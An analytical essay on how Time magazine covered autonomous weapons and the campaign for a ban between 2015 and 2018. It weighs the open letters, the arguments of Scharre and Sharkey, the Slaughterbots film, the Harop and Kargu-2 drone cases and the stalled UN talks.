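# Time magazine on autonomous weapons and the campaign to ban killer robots, 2015 to 2021

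## The dispute over autonomous weapons and what Time published on it

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Campaigners and headline writers call such weapons "killer robots". Since 2013 a coalition of non-governmental organisations has sought an international treaty to ban them. Many researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics support a ban, and by 2018 about two dozen governments did too. The United States and Russia have resisted, arguing that existing law is enough, and some defence analysts doubt that a blanket ban could work.

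The American news magazine Time began covering the dispute in July 2015, when a group of scientists and technology executives published an open letter calling for a ban. By April 2018 it had published at least three more pieces on the subject, all very different in kind.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The definition depends on who decides what to attack and whether to use force against it. In Perrigo's (2018) article for Time, the roboticist Noel Sharkey explained that campaigners wanted to ban only "the critical functions of target selection and applying violent force". A machine that flies, navigates or recognises objects on its own falls outside the definition as long as a person makes those two decisions.

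A remotely piloted drone has no crew aboard, but it is clearly not an autonomous weapon, because a distant operator picks the target and fires. Time's September 2017 opinion essay *The world must keep 'killer robots' from forever changing how we fight* said that more than 30 countries had armed drones or were developing them, and that humans had so far kept the decision to use lethal force. Flying autonomously does not make a drone an autonomous weapon either. In January 2017 the US Department of Defense released a video of 103 drones flying over California as a swarm, with an algorithm setting their paths in real time. They carried no weapons, so they were autonomous aircraft rather than autonomous weapons, and Perrigo cites them only as a sign of where the technology was heading.

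Missile defence systems select incoming projectiles and shoot them down faster than a human operator could, so Sharkey's two functions, selecting a target and applying force, cover them if taken literally. Sharkey nonetheless assured Time that the campaigners' proposal would not affect missile defence. The exception presumably depends on the target being a rocket rather than a person, and on the narrow settings in which militaries let these systems fire.

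The campaigners' written definition leaves more room for such an exception. In *Report on Activities*, Wareham (2018) defines the weapons as systems that identify targets, select them and apply force "without meaningful human control". Under the campaigners' standard, a human must decide on both the target and the use of force. Someone who switches on an anti-rocket battery has arguably made both decisions in advance. How much control is enough remains open, and Wareham concedes that governments disagree about it.

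The Harop is an Israeli loitering munition, a drone that can circle over an area and then dive onto a target. Perrigo calls it fully autonomous because it can attack radar signals without human direction, but a person can also direct it. It is therefore an autonomous weapon in only one of its modes, and an observer on the ground may be unable to tell which mode the operator chose. According to the opinion essay Time had published half a year earlier, militaries had used automated engagements only against high-speed rockets and missiles. Both accounts can be true only if nobody had yet used the Harop in its autonomous mode, and Perrigo does not establish whether anyone had.

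Software that only analyses images is further from the definition. The best-known example is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017 that used machine learning to pick out objects in drone video. Shane and Wakabayashi (2018), in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*, describe it as a programme that interprets video imagery and could improve the targeting of drone strikes. On that description, the software helps people find targets but does not decide to attack them.

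None of this requires a machine with human-level intelligence, although that is what many people picture. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, told Perrigo that some people hear "autonomous weapon" and think of the Terminator, while others think of a robot vacuum cleaner with a gun. Diplomats had a version of the same trouble. After a round of talks in April 2018 the chair, the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill, sorted their attempts at a definition into four approaches, which Wareham summarises:

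- Set aside the characteristics that have no bearing on the treaty under which the talks take place, and collect those that do.
- Draw up a master list of characteristics, then test each against technical, legal and humanitarian, or political and security criteria.
- Ask which functions and decisions people hand over to the machine, and leave levels of autonomy and other technical features out of it.
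- Start from the consequences, desirable and undesirable, that such weapons could have.

The campaigners' definition is closest to the third because it concerns the decision a human gives up rather than the machine's intelligence.

### The institute, the coalition and the treaty

The Future of Life Institute organised the open letter and released it on 27 July 2015, a day before it was presented at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. *Elon Musk joins the call for a ban on autonomous weapons* (Huddleston, 2015) describes the institute as a Boston-based research organisation whose co-founders include Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The letter's signatories included Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the linguist Noam Chomsky.

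The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots is the coalition of non-governmental organisations behind the push for a treaty. It began in April 2013, two years before the letter, and asked for a preemptive ban, a prohibition that states agree on before anyone uses the weapon. In Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind*, Sharkey recalls setting up the International Committee for Robot Arms Control with three other academics in 2009. That committee later joined with other groups to form the Campaign, which had 130 member organisations in 60 countries by the time of the article.

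Governments discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2014) gives the treaty's membership as 118 nations, and Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* calls it the main venue of the debate. States have used it to ban blinding laser weapons. It regulates landmines but does not ban them, and Time had to correct its 2018 feature on this point. Its members decide by consensus, so a few governments can hold up a ban that most others want.

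Time twice gave the wrong year for the start of these talks. A book excerpt it ran in October 2015 puts the first meeting in 2013, and Perrigo writes that talks had taken place every year since 2013. Wareham of the Campaign, which attended the meetings and kept count, dates the first to 2014, with 87 states present, and counts the April 2018 meeting as the fifth. Perrigo's remark that the talks were "entering their fifth year" fits the later date. The error is small, but it makes the diplomacy look a year slower than it was.

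### Time's articles from 2015 to 2018

Nolan Feeney wrote Time's first known piece on the dispute, a news brief published the day the letter was released. *Media Coverage on Killer Robots* (Pattillo, 2015), a press list compiled for the Campaign, gives its headline as "Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking, Steve Wozniak Call for Ban on AI Weapons". *Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking join call for ban on artificially intelligent weapons* (Siegel, 2015), published on the robotics site Robohub, reproduces the brief's opening sentence, which names Hawking and Musk first and then "scores" of AI and robotics experts. The rest of the brief, including whom it quotes, is unconfirmed.

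Three months later Time ran an excerpt from *The Pentagon's Brain*, a book about DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. *The Pentagon Wants Their Killer Robot*, a blog post published the next day (WNU Editor, 2015), credits the excerpt to Annie Jacobsen. Scharre wrote the September 2017 essay, and Billy Perrigo wrote the April 2018 feature.

| Date | Author | Kind of piece | Occasion | People quoted |
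|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 July 2015 | Nolan Feeney | News brief | Release of the 2015 open letter | Unconfirmed; the opening sentence names Hawking and Musk and quotes the letter |
| October 2015 | Annie Jacobsen | Book excerpt | Publication of *The Pentagon's Brain* | Garrett Kenyon, David Gardiner, Noel Sharkey, Stephen Goose, Steve Omohundro, Stephen Hawking |
| 25 September 2017 | Paul Scharre | Opinion essay (TIME Ideas) | A second open letter, from more than 100 heads of AI and robotics firms | No individual; the essay quotes the letter |
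| 9 April 2018 | Perrigo | Reported feature | Start of a week of talks in Geneva | Paul Scharre, Noel Sharkey, Mary Wareham, Elke Schwarz, a Defense Department spokesperson, Stuart Russell |

The list may well be incomplete. It has no entry after April 2018, but Time may have published pieces between 2019 and 2021 that are missing here. The evidence is better for the Geneva talks of November 2017. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities* (2018) lists 161 English-language articles about those talks, and none is from Time.

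Articles in the business magazine Fortune are easy to mistake for Time's because both magazines covered some of the same events. Huddleston wrote about the 2015 letter in Fortune on the same day that Feeney wrote about it in Time. Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018), a Bloomberg story, reported Google's decision to let its Project Maven contract lapse. Neither Fortune article belongs in the table, and no Time article on the Google protest has been found.

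### Why the kind of piece matters

Feeney's headline is weak evidence of any view at Time, because a news brief repeats an announcement. The claims in the brief came from the letter, and the choice of famous names came largely from the organisers, who had those signatures to offer. Time's coverage also resembled nearly everyone else's that day. Pattillo counted 1,821 articles about the letter worldwide, 594 of them in English, and noted that much of the attention went to prominent signatories.

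When a magazine prints a book excerpt, it chooses the passage and the headline, but the reporting and the argument are the book author's. Here the headline, which Siegel (2015) copied in *Inside the Pentagon’s effort to build a killer robot*, presents the killer robot as a project under way, while most of the text concerns two laboratories, one that models primate vision on a supercomputer and one that studies how to regrow limbs. Jacobsen asserts in the excerpt that DARPA's brain and prosthetics research has a second use in building "hunter-killer robots", and suggests that this might explain the agency's interest in the brain. No official confirms it. Kenyon, who runs the vision project, calls robot assassins "a very bad idea" and stresses the technical hurdles. The excerpt also treats autonomous weapons, sentient machines and a superintelligent rival to humanity as one worry, though they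 are separate.

Time printed a notice under Scharre's opinion essay that opinions in the section "do not necessarily reflect the views of TIME editors". Scharre's employer, a think tank called the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), listed the essay among its own commentaries as *Why We Must Not Build Automated Weapons of War* (2017). The essay is considerably more doubtful about treaties than that title or Time's headline, both of which read like calls for prohibition. Anyone who judged Time's coverage by its headlines would therefore put the essay on the wrong side of the dispute.

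That leaves the feature as the only one of the four in which Time demonstrably did its own reporting at length, chose whom to ask and answered for the result, down to the correction at the foot of the page. Its six voices are:

- **Paul Scharre**, of CNAS. Perrigo tells readers that Scharre had worked for the Pentagon and helped to establish its policy on autonomy. Carnegie Council's *Army of None* (2018), which introduces a talk on Scharre's book, adds service as an Army Ranger in Iraq and Afghanistan.
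- **Noel Sharkey**, a professor, head judge on the BBC programme *Robot Wars* and a leading member of the Campaign.
- **Mary Wareham**, the Campaign's coordinator, who worked for Human Rights Watch.
- **Elke Schwarz**, a specialist in the ethics of violent technologies and a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control.
- **A spokesperson for the US Department of Defense**, unnamed, who gave Time a statement.
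- **Stuart Russell**, professor of artificial intelligence at Berkeley. Perrigo quotes Russell from the end of *Slaughterbots*, a film of November 2017 about swarms of killer drones, and names Russell as its creator.

Perrigo also quotes an unnamed spokesman on the California drone swarm, but that remark describes the technology and takes no side.

Three of the six belong to the same coalition, the Campaign, which a reader of the feature could easily miss. Perrigo identifies Sharkey and Wareham with the Campaign but introduces Schwarz only through the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which Wareham lists among the Campaign's co-founders. The three supply eight of the quoted passages on the dispute, compared with four from Scharre and one from the Defense Department. Scharre had contact with the Campaign too, and was a guest speaker at one of its briefings in Geneva two days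 after the feature appeared.

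## The case for a ban as Time reported it

The signatories of the 2015 letter made their case in 437 words, nearly all about what would happen once autonomous weapons existed in large numbers. Perrigo's 2018 feature, in which members of the Campaign made most of the case for a ban, includes two arguments missing from the letter: an objection in principle to a machine deciding to kill someone, and the question of who would be responsible for a mistake.

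### The letter's premises

The text that the Future of Life Institute (2015) released has four steps:

1. AI has advanced so far that militaries could deploy autonomous weapons "within years, not decades".
2. If any major military power pushes ahead with them, a global arms race is "virtually inevitable".
3. Unlike nuclear weapons, they need no costly or rare materials, so every significant military power will mass-produce them. They will then reach the black market, and through it terrorists, dictators and warlords, for whom they would be ideal tools of assassination and ethnic killing.
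4. States should therefore ban offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.

The signatories added that most AI researchers have no wish to build weapons and fear a public backlash against their field if others do.

Whether the weapons were feasible depended on how well they had to work. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2022), Stuart Russell, who proposed the letter, recalls that all the component technologies existed by 2015, from agile quadcopters to self-driving-car software that could track people in video. His robotics colleagues estimated that the weapons would take "18 months, tops", while Human Rights Watch and a group of Nobel Peace Prize winners still spoke of 20 to 30 years.

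Ganascia, Tessier and Powers (2018) thought the letter's timetable was far too short. In *On the Autonomy and Threat of "Killer Robots"*, they wrote that existing software could match a radar or a tank against a database of signatures but could not tell whether civilians were nearby. If people cannot tell child soldiers from children playing war in a photograph, no machine will learn to do so from that photograph.

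That is a good objection to the idea of a lawful autonomous weapon, but a weaker one to the letter, because the warlords the letter describes would not insist on lawfulness. Russell points out that a weapon that works 80% of the time is good enough by military standards. He also cites a 2021 UN report that Turkish Kargu drones hunted down retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. If the report is right, the letter's estimate of "years, not decades" was about right for crude weapons.

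The signatories gave much less support for their claim that an arms race was virtually inevitable, offering little reason beyond the weapons' low cost. The claim also raises a problem for the ban they proposed, since states that eager to race would be hard to hold to a treaty.

The prediction that such weapons would be cheap has held up better. According to DSHR's Blog's *Drones* (2024), the war in Ukraine has cut the cost of a precision strike by a factor of ten to a hundred, putting them within reach of armed groups and even individuals, though it has not yet produced swarms of autonomous assassins. But the low cost also helps critics of a ban, because a treaty between states will not stop a terrorist group that can build the weapon from ordinary parts.

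Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Australia who announced the letter with Russell, acknowledged in The Conversation that terrorists care little for UN protocols. He argued that a ban would force them to develop the weapons themselves, because nobody would be selling them, and that armies could still use any defensive technology they liked. His first point was probably stronger in 2015 than it is now.

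The word "offensive" makes the letter's ban narrower than the Campaign's, as a critic noted in The Conversation's *AI researchers should not retreat from battlefield robots*. The signatories did not explain where defence ends. Walsh told Communications of the ACM that they had also left "autonomous" imprecise on purpose, to give diplomats room to negotiate. But Scharre's think tank, CNAS (2015), replied two days after the letter's release that states must first agree on a definition, because some participants in the UN talks thought existing systems already qualified, while Britain held that autonomous weapons "do not and may never" exist.

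### The famous names in Time's brief

Feeney's headline named no AI researcher, and the word "scores" in the opening sentence, as Siegel copied it, considerably understated how many had signed. Walsh's article, published the same day, put the number of researchers at more than 1,000. Two days later, Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, counted over 1,700 researchers, plus 11,000 other signatories.

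Other outlets also emphasized celebrities. About four in five of the headlines about the letter that Pattillo lists for 27 July name Musk, Hawking or both, including those in the New York Times, the Guardian and the Wall Street Journal. Pattillo counts 1,821 articles in total, but these reflect fewer separate editorial decisions because many outlets ran versions of the same Associated Press or AFP story. Time apparently did not, since the wire stories in the list are dated 28 July, a day after Feeney's brief. It therefore seems to have chosen the same emphasis independently.

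Other outlets covered the story differently. The Associated Press headline was "Scientists worry about arms race in artificial intelligence". NPR's report, which GBH carried as *Researchers Warn Against Autonomous Weapons Arms Race* (2015), led with researchers and credited the idea to Russell, though it too mentioned Musk and Hawking early. CBS News opened with Musk and Hawking but reported that both were advisers to the Future of Life Institute and that Musk had given it $10 million that January.

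The order of names matters because the researchers were the better evidence. Hawking was a physicist and Musk an entrepreneur, and both were already known for warning about AI in general. Popular Science's *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable* dismissed their signatures for those reasons and treated those of researchers such as Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio as the news. Both were pioneers of deep learning who signed despite having little patience with talk of an AI apocalypse. Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, and 21 of the lab's staff also signed, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015). A reader who saw only Time's headline would have learned that celebrities were worried, but could easily have missed that the people able to build the technology opposed this use of it.

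Famous names also made it easier to confuse the letter with fears of a machine uprising. Kaplan (2015), in *Robot Weapons*, a New York Times opinion piece, complained that much of the online coverage used stills from the Terminator films. The Campaign did not want that association either. Project Ploughshares' *The military, AI, and why it's time to worry* quotes Wareham as saying that the worry was conventional weapons that were gaining autonomy and "beginning to sneak in".

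### What campaigners told Time in 2018

*A Global Arms Race for Killer Robots Is Transforming the Battlefield*, Perrigo's feature for Time, covers the campaigners' arguments at greater length. The first is Sharkey's proposal to ban only two functions, target selection and the use of force. The proposal is a response to critics who thought a ban would hold back civilian AI.

Critics can reply that even two functions are hard to separate from what human commanders do. According to Ganascia and colleagues, a soldier used to aim at a particular target, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon describes the target in advance with an abstract rule. A person still makes a choice, but earlier and with less information. A ban would have to define how specific the rule must be for that choice to count as human target selection.

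Exempting weapons that attack only other machines does not remove the problem. In an example from Popular Science, a swarm built to destroy enemy drones finds them above a crowd of civilians and attacks before any operator can react. Perrigo included a version of this argument in Scharre's remark that a ban works best when it is clear what is permitted and what is forbidden.

Elke Schwarz's two objections went unanswered. The first was that neural networks can hide bias. They learn from large amounts of data, and even their makers do not know exactly how they work, so a prejudice in the data can affect the choice of whom to attack without anyone noticing. Schwarz warned against assuming that a judgement becomes "neutral and sanitized" once it is built into a machine.

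A defender of the weapons could answer that soldiers are biased and opaque too, and that engineers can at least run a machine through thousands of test cases before anyone deploys it. But testing helps only if the cases resemble the battlefield, and somebody has to decide what counts as a correct answer. Ganascia and colleagues, who criticize the letter, also ask who would specify the algorithms and how anyone would prove that they comply with the laws of war.

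Schwarz also asked who would be responsible if facial recognition picked out the wrong person. Heather Roff, a political scientist who helped draft the 2015 letter, had expressed the same fear to Popular Science: "Suddenly everything becomes an accident." War crimes generally require intent, which a machine does not have.

Proponents reply, as Russell reports in Issues in Science and Technology, that the law already holds the humans who launch the attack responsible, for criminal intent if they meant the killing and for criminal negligence if they were careless. Perrigo does not include this reply, though it is a serious one. It is strongest when a commander could have foreseen the error. If nobody could have, a court would have to treat launching an unpredictable weapon as reckless in itself, and it is uncertain whether courts would.

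The feature gives the moral objection one sentence. Perrigo calls it the final concern and in many ways the simplest, writing that for many people, delegating a life-or-death decision to a machine crosses a moral line. Campaigners ranked it much higher. In a statement to the Geneva talks on the day the feature appeared, Human Rights Watch listed legal, technical and security reasons for a ban, then said ethical concerns "trump all". It tied these concerns to the Martens Clause, a provision of humanitarian law that protects people under "the principles of humanity and the dictates of the public conscience" where no specific rule applies.

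Revulsion may be a poor guide, however. In *How killer robots will save us all*, an article for The Week, Waldman suggested that people might accept a higher death toll to avoid a single death by robot, because they would feel more in control. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow argues that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is better than critics admit, but that using the weapons is still wrong because of what respect for persons requires in war. This objection would still apply if machines made fewer mistakes than soldiers.

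### The claim that machines would spare civilians

The roboticist Ronald Arkin is the best-known advocate of the claim that machines might make fewer mistakes. In a reply to the calls for a ban, posted by Georgia Tech (2015) that August, he argued that an outright ban was premature because autonomous systems might cause fewer civilian casualties and less property damage than human fighters. Part of the reasoning, as Ganascia and colleagues summarise it, is that a machine stays calm in any circumstance and obeys the rules of war. Arkin limits the claim to high-intensity wars between states and to special missions such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding a perimeter. Like many campaigners, he starts from the premise that the present level of civilian deaths is unacceptable.

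Russell calls the protection of civilians perhaps the most serious argument for the weapons, and notes that the American and British delegations in Geneva relied on it. He responds by separating the harm done in each attack from the number of attacks. Better recognition might reduce the harm per attack, but cheap weapons that put no soldier at risk could lead to more attacks. If machines halved the civilian deaths per attack while attacks tripled, total deaths would rise by half. Arkin's claim and the letter's warning can therefore both be true, and the dispute depends on how widely armies and armed groups would use the weapons, which nobody could measure in 2015 or 2018.

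Perrigo's feature reports the campaigners' fear of mistaken killings, but the most important reply it leaves out is that some specialists expected autonomous weapons to lead to fewer of them. The Defense Department's statement to Time refers to "potential challenges and benefits" of autonomous weapons, but neither the spokesperson nor Perrigo explains what the benefits might be.

### *Slaughterbots* and Russell's appeal

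*Slaughterbots* shows an arms company's sales pitch for tiny drones that carry explosives and recognise faces. Perrigo describes a scene in which the drones surround four fleeing men and kill them within seconds, and the chaos that follows when terrorists obtain the weapon. The feature quotes Russell's closing warning that "the window to act is closing fast", but does not mention that the Future of Life Institute paid for the film.

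The argument behind the film is more specific than Perrigo's summary. Russell had concluded that moral appeals alone would not move the governments that mattered, so he wanted to appeal to their self-interest. In Issues in Science and Technology, he describes a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish that could kill with three grams of explosive. A shipping container could hold a million of them, and because none would need a human supervisor, whoever owned the container would have a weapon of mass destruction.

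An attack could also grow from ten deaths to a hundred thousand without crossing an obvious threshold like the first use of a nuclear bomb. Perrigo reports that campaigners think the risks may be greater than those of nuclear weapons because AI is complex and unpredictable. Russell's scenario, by contrast, is frightening even if every drone works as designed.

Scharre had already published a rebuttal, CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), which grants that the film "works great" as propaganda but calls it a miserable failure as an argument. Mind Matters (2018) reproduces the four assumptions that Scharre disputes: that governments would mass-produce such drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence would exist, that governments could not keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists could carry out large coordinated attacks. In a later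 exchange with the film's defenders, introduced by CNAS (2018), Scharre observed that the two sides agreed on what was technically feasible but disagreed about how people and institutions would respond.

A person can believe in the threat without supporting a ban. Weaver, a computer security researcher who builds low-cost autonomous drones, feared that the slaughterbots were coming and wanted governments to fund research on defences. Perrigo did not quote Scharre about the film, although Scharre's rebuttal was less than four months old. The feature's only criticism of *Slaughterbots* is that the film failed to persuade the diplomats.

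### How campaigners reached the press

Russell became one of the dispute's most quotable scientists partly because Human Rights Watch emailed in February 2013 to invite Russell to support a new campaign against killer robots. By Russell's count, hundreds of media interviews and events followed. Roff spoke to the BBC about the 2015 letter. According to Article 36's *AI experts call for autonomous weapons to be banned*, Roff was working with that British organisation on a study of meaningful human control that the Future of Life Institute funded.

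The grant for that work was $104,000, and Popular Science traced the money to Musk's $10 million donation. Musk had donated to the institute and signed its letter, and his name came first in Time's headline.

None of this suggests bad faith. Walsh told readers of The Conversation that he had signed the letter, and Article 36 published its funding on its website. Opponents of a ban also wrote for the press, but Arkin and Scharre were mostly reacting to events that supporters had created. Russell and Walsh announced the letter at a press conference at a major AI conference, with the full text ready to print, and *Slaughterbots* was released to coincide with the UN talks.

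Perrigo's feature marked the Campaign's fifth anniversary as well as the Geneva talks, and it quotes the Campaign's launch letter. Perrigo also writes in the opening paragraph that many of the experts gathering in Geneva feared a "third revolution in warfare", a phrase the 2015 letter had helped to popularise. Ganascia and colleagues found the comparison with gunpowder and nuclear weapons obscure, because those brought large increases in firepower and autonomy does not.

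Human Rights Watch then cited press coverage at the diplomatic talks in Geneva, opening its statement by welcoming the previous week's "big headlines" about a boycott threat against a South Korean research institute and a protest by Google employees. It presented both to the delegates as evidence of public revulsion.

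## The case against a blanket ban and the stalled UN talks

Few of the governments that resisted a ban explained their reasons to Time at length. Scharre made the fullest argument against a ban. He agreed with campaigners that autonomous weapons were dangerous but doubted that a treaty would stop countries from building them.

### Scharre's 2017 essay

Scharre's essay for Time starts from a second open letter, in which the heads of more than 100 AI and robotics companies warned that others could turn their work into autonomous weapons. He saw "a certain irony" in this, because the signatories were building the technology they feared. He asked why, if the danger was so urgent, they did not slow their research and give the diplomats more time.

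He answered that it would make no difference. Stealth technology came out of secret defence laboratories and the military kept tight control of it, but autonomy is widely available. A hobby drone that costs a few hundred dollars can take off, land, follow a moving object and avoid obstacles by itself, and the Islamic State was already strapping bombs to small drones. An agreement among companies to stop would fail as soon as one of them broke it.

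Scharre then applied the same reasoning to countries, which might lose a war if they kept their word while others cheated, whereas a company might forgo profits. Some despots have used chemical weapons despite wide condemnation, and he expected rogue regimes and terrorists to treat autonomous weapons the same way. If the weapons proved decisive, a treaty that disarmed only law-abiding countries would be "the worst of all possible worlds".

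Scharre did not try to show that this condition holds, though much depends on it. A country that renounced autonomous weapons could keep its remotely piloted drones and, under the campaigners' proposal, its missile defences. It would lose only the advantage a drone gains from choosing its own targets. That advantage could be large when an enemy jams the radio link or attacks too fast for human operators, but it may be modest otherwise. The spread of the technology is also weaker evidence against a ban than it seems, since most states have given up chemical weapons even though many of the ingredients are in everyday industrial use.

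Scharre noticed that the signatories of the 2015 letter had asked for a ban, while those of the 2017 letter asked governments only to find some way of protecting people. He thought the later signatories probably understood how hard a ban would be. But he quoted none of them saying so, and the more than 100 executives who signed may simply have found a vague request easier to agree on.

Scharre described a mixed record of past bans. Attempts to ban crossbows, firearms, surprise attacks by submarines and the bombing of cities all failed, as did the ban on poison gas in the First World War. Yet armies held back from using gas on the battlefields of the Second World War, and Cold War governments signed treaties against chemical and biological weapons and against placing nuclear weapons in space or on the seabed. The United States and the Soviet Union pulled back from neutron bombs and anti-satellite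 weapons without a formal treaty. More recently, states have banned blinding lasers, land mines and cluster munitions. He inferred that a weapon is easier to ban when few countries have it, when people find it horrifying and when it brings little military benefit.

Autonomous weapons do badly on the first of these tests if the technology is as common as Scharre believed. As for the second, NPR (2021) reported that 62% of respondents opposed the weapons in a global survey the Campaign commissioned in 2020, although opposition is milder than the horror that poison gas arouses. The military benefit of autonomous weapons was still largely a guess in 2017. But land mines would have done badly on the tests too, since they were cheap, common and useful to almost any army, and many states still banned them. Failing Scharre's tests therefore makes a weapon hard to ban, but not impossible.

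The call in Time's headline to keep killer robots from changing warfare reflects one part of the essay, since Scharre thought all countries might be better off without the weapons. But he also called the situation a security dilemma, meaning no country can safely hold back unless its rivals do.

### Retaliation or stigma

Scharre told Perrigo more bluntly, in an interview for Time's 2018 feature, that countries in a major war will break a treaty if an incredible new weapon would help them win. "What restrains countries is reciprocity," he said, meaning that each side fears the other will use the same weapon in return. Perrigo writes that this thinking drives American policy on autonomy, and compares it to the Cold War doctrine of mutually assured destruction.

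Sharkey wanted a treaty to "stigmatize the technology, and set up international norms". A government might then hesitate to use an autonomous weapon even against an enemy that could not hit back.

Both sides cited the bombing of cities, which diplomats tried repeatedly to ban before the Second World War. "But there were no treaties," Sharkey told Perrigo. "And then it became normal." Bombing went on to kill hundreds of thousands of civilians in Europe alone. Scharre had listed it among the bans that failed, but if Sharkey is right that states never concluded a treaty, it shows only that such bans are hard to agree on, not that states would have broken one. Poison gas in the First World War is better evidence for Scharre, because the main belligerents had already promised not to use it.

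Other cases fit both theories. Governments had signed a ban on gas before the Second World War, but they also feared retaliation, and nobody can say how much each contributed to their restraint. Perrigo offers a more recent example from Syria, where the government used nerve gas despite the stigma and at times drew more international condemnation for it than for its air raids, which killed many more civilians.

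Perrigo oversimplifies in this comparison by describing nerve gas as illegal and aerial bombardment as legal. Bombing is a lawful method of war, but deliberately bombing civilians is illegal, as Perrigo acknowledges in the next paragraph. Sharkey argued that a specific treaty was needed because the general rule had failed to prevent such attacks.

Scharre's mechanism, fear of retaliation, restrains an attacker only if the enemy can respond in kind, and it does little to deter a terrorist group with no territory to defend. The enemy also has to know which weapon the attacker used, and that may be impossible with autonomous weapons.

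### The Harop and the Kargu-2

In April 2016 a Harop drone reportedly killed seven people in Nagorno-Karabakh, a territory disputed by Armenia and Azerbaijan. The Harop can work alone or under human direction, so Perrigo concluded that nobody could tell whether the seven were the first people killed by a killer robot.

The wreckage would look much the same whether the drone was operating autonomously or a human was steering it. The target might offer a clue, because Perrigo describes the autonomous mode as homing in on radar signals. A strike on people far from any radar would therefore suggest that a human had steered the drone, but Perrigo does not report what it hit. The best evidence would be the attacker's records, which an army at war has little reason to release.

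This makes a ban hard to draft. Outlawing the Harop would prohibit a weapon that a person can control, but if the ban covered only its autonomous mode, inspectors could not see from outside which mode was set. Perrigo uses the Harop to support Scharre's view that a ban needs a sharp line between what is allowed and what is not. The Harop is equally a problem for Scharre's reliance on retaliation, because an army that cannot tell which mode its enemy used does not know whether it has grounds to retaliate.

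The case also raised doubts about whether a ban could still be preemptive. Wareham told Time of "constant debate" within the Campaign about when to drop the word "preemptive" from its demand. Nation Thailand reported that in a later war between the same two countries, drones devastated Armenia's army and Azerbaijan won large areas of territory. It also reported that governments had dozens of projects to develop loitering munitions. Whether or not the drones in that war chose their own targets, armies could see how useful they were, so a ban looked harder to obtain by Scharre's third test.

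The same uncertainty arose in Libya. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces of the Government of National Accord, with Turkish military support, had deployed weapons such as the Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone against Khalifa Haftar's troops. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) quotes the panel's statement that these weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator.

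That sentence describes a capability but does not establish that the drones attacked without an operator on the day, and the panel did not say for certain that they killed anyone. According to NPR, Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, noted that the panel had left unclear whether the Kargu-2 was operating autonomously or manually. Another specialist, Franke, questioned whether it had caused any casualties. These doubts weaken Russell's use of the Libyan case as evidence that autonomous weapons had already reached the battlefield.

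The press noticed the story about two months late and mostly hedged it. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) called it probably the first known killing by a weapon of this kind, "if confirmed". *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case from the International Committee of the Red Cross, reprints a Verge article that traces a week of such headlines to a single 548-page UN report. *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), argues that definitions will not get any easier, so states should settle them now.

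A few web searches found no Time article about the Kargu-2 or about the Geneva talks between 2019 and 2021, but that is too little searching to conclude that Time published none. Perrigo's passage on the Harop described the essential problem to Time's readers three years before the Libyan case made it widely known.

### What the governments wanted

The US Defense Department told Time that it supported the Geneva discussions and wanted them grounded "in reality rather than speculative scenarios". Lawyers who have to define a weapon could reasonably ask for such grounding. But a preemptive ban concerns something that has not happened yet. If governments wait until the scenarios are no longer speculative, some armies will already depend on the weapons and be reluctant to give them up.

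The department already had a policy requiring that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Perrigo describes the Campaign's demand for meaningful human control as similar, except that the Campaign wanted it written into international law. The two differ more than that suggests, because "appropriate" lets the department decide how much judgement a situation calls for, which might sometimes be very little. The department can also rewrite its own policy, whereas a treaty would bind it until the United States withdrew.

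Russia shared the American view that existing law was sufficient. In July 2017 the Russian arms maker Kalashnikov had announced that it was developing a weapon that would use neural networks to make "shoot-no shoot" decisions. China remained "muted", in Perrigo's word, though by 2016 it had tested autonomous technologies on land, at sea and in the air. Schwarz thought the three powers had a strategic reason for their reluctance, because they were competing to lead in AI.

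On the other side, 22 countries had formally backed a preemptive ban, but Perrigo notes that none of them was developing the technology and most had small militaries. Most other countries were hedging, as Scharre had written in Time the year before. No major military power had said it planned to build autonomous weapons, but few had ruled them out.

### The talks from 2014 to 2026

Under the Convention's consensus rule, the 22 could not have outvoted the United States or Russia even if there had been five times as many of them. The rule's one attraction for campaigners is that any ban that passed would have the agreement of the countries most able to build the weapons. Wareham told Time in 2018 that she was optimistic because the major powers investing in autonomous weapons were "all in the same room".

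Supporters of a ban could instead leave the UN talks and write their own treaty, as states did for land mines and cluster munitions, but the powers that objected could refuse to join. The value of such a treaty depends largely on whether Sharkey or Scharre is right about past bans. On Sharkey's view, it could stigmatise the weapons even for countries that never signed, while Scharre's view implies that it would change little, because those countries would still be watching what their rivals built.

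Time mistakenly wrote that the Convention had banned land mines, and later corrected the claim. The error matters to this choice because a forum that had outlawed such a common and useful weapon would have been a promising place to seek a ban on autonomous ones. The Convention's real precedent, the ban on blinding lasers, was a far easier case.

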